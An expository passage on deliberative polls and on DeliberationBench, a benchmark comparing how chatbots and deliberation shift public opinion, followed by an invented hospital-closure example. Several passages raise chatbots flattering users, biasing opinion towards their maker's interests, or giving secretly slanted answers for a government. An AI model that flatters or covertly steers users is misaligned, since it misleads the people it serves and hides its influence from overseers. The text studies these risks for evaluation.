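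Chance could also produce it. Someone whose usual answer is 8 out of 10 will sometimes say 10, and will then probably give a lower answer next time even if nobody has talked to her. To separate this from the effect of discussion, researchers need a similar group that answers the questions twice without deliberating.

Lafont's argument against shortcuts applies to any proposal to let such a sample decide. Suppose 500 people deliberate and come to favour a carbon tax that most of the country still opposes. If the government introduces the tax because they recommended it, millions of people will have to obey a law justified by reasons they never heard and might not accept. The objection is much weaker if the government instead publishes the result and lets people argue about it.

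### A benchmark for chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge the influence of AI systems. People who disagree about a tax will also disagree about which way a chatbot should move its users' opinions of it, but they may still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation did, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable.

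The benchmark has 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They cover taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy, but more than half are about how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the assigned topic lasted 10 minutes on average.

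About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political proposals, and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction and include people who simply answered differently the second time, so the net change in public opinion would be smaller.

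Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. An association this strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for the others). People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversation seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

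The AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together, however. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 in the conversations, though the rise was not clearly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users more than a political opponent in a discussion group would, but they did not test this.

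They acknowledge the benchmark's limits. All the data are American, and some of the polls will soon be out of date. The researchers had already left out immigration because the facts had changed so much. A chatbot could also inform people better than a deliberative poll did and score lower as a result. They therefore don't want companies to train models to score well. They recommend looking closely at large differences, especially where a chatbot's influence benefits the company that made it.

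A correlation can also miss a bias that shifts support for every proposal by the same amount. Suppose three proposals would help AI companies. Deliberation changes support for them by +4, 0 and −4 points, and a chatbot changes it by +7, +3 and −1. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot has left support for each proposal three points higher than deliberation did, which benefits its maker. Detecting this bias requires comparing the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern.

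The models in this study behaved as they do by default. A good result would not apply to the same model with hidden instructions to argue for one side, or to next year's version.

### One policy, six answers

An invented example shows how these tests can disagree. A government wants to close 30 small hospitals and replace them with five large ones. Before anyone campaigns, 43% of adults support the plan. The government's campaign reaches 80% of adults and raises support among them by 25 percentage points. Opponents reach only 20%, and lower support among them by the same amount. If the effects simply add up, support becomes:

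43 + (0.8 × 25) − (0.2 × 25) = 58

Parliament passes the plan. That winter, snow delays ambulances and support falls to 48%, so the government cancels six of the closures. Any 50,000 voters can force a referendum within 100 days after a law passes, but opponents collect only 30,000 signatures. A deliberative poll, in which people hear both sides and question doctors, finds 55% in favour.

| Test | What happens | Result |
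|---|---|---|
| Does policy match majority opinion? | 58% support the plan when it passes | Pass |
| Does policy follow changes that elites did not cause? | Support falls by 10 points after the snow, and six closures are cancelled | Pass, unless ministers were reacting to the snow themselves |
| Does opinion survive opposing arguments? | If all adults heard the opponents' case, support would be 38% | Fail |
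| Do rivals have comparable reach? | The government reaches 80% of adults and opponents 20% | Fail |
| Can citizens reverse the policy? | They have the right to a referendum but fall 20,000 signatures short | Pass on paper |
| Does opinion survive deliberation? | 55% support the plan after hearing both sides | Pass |

The sharpest disagreement is between the 38% and 55% results. Both groups had heard the case against the plan, but those in the deliberative poll, where support was 55%, had also heard the doctors' answers to it. If the government's claims were true, Mansbridge could call its campaign education, since it moved majority opinion roughly where deliberation would have. But the government won that majority in an unfair contest. With equal reach, the two campaigns would have cancelled out and support would have stayed at 43%.

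Disch would probably object that every row of the table concerns the government's own plan. Some people might have preferred to keep the small hospitals and buy more ambulances, but neither campaign mentioned this option. A deliberative poll would reveal that preference only if the organisers thought to ask about it. Sabl's advice, by contrast, suggests taking the 58% seriously as what citizens now think, even though the campaign helped to produce it.

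The result for reversal depends on the result for reach. Opponents contacted a fifth of adults and collected 30,000 signatures. If signatures rise in proportion to reach, contacting only a third of adults would have produced the 50,000 they needed. Pettit's channel exists, but the opponents can't afford to use it. The legal right to reverse the plan also loses value once the government has sold the hospital buildings.

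The timing of the deliberative poll matters for any benchmark like DeliberationBench. Suppose deliberation brings support for the plan to 55% whenever it takes place. It would raise support by 12 points, from 43%, if held before the campaign, but lower it by three points, from 58%, if held afterwards. A chatbot that moved its users towards the plan would therefore shift opinion in the same direction as the early poll and in the opposite direction to the late one, even if its behaviour stayed the same. Researchers who want a baseline free of the government's influence would have to poll people before the campaign begins.

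If the government had instead made its case through slanted answers from a popular chatbot, with the same effect on opinion, most of the table would stay the same, but nobody outside the company could fill in the row on reach. To run the test, a regulator or researcher would need access to the company's records of how many people had received the slanted answers.
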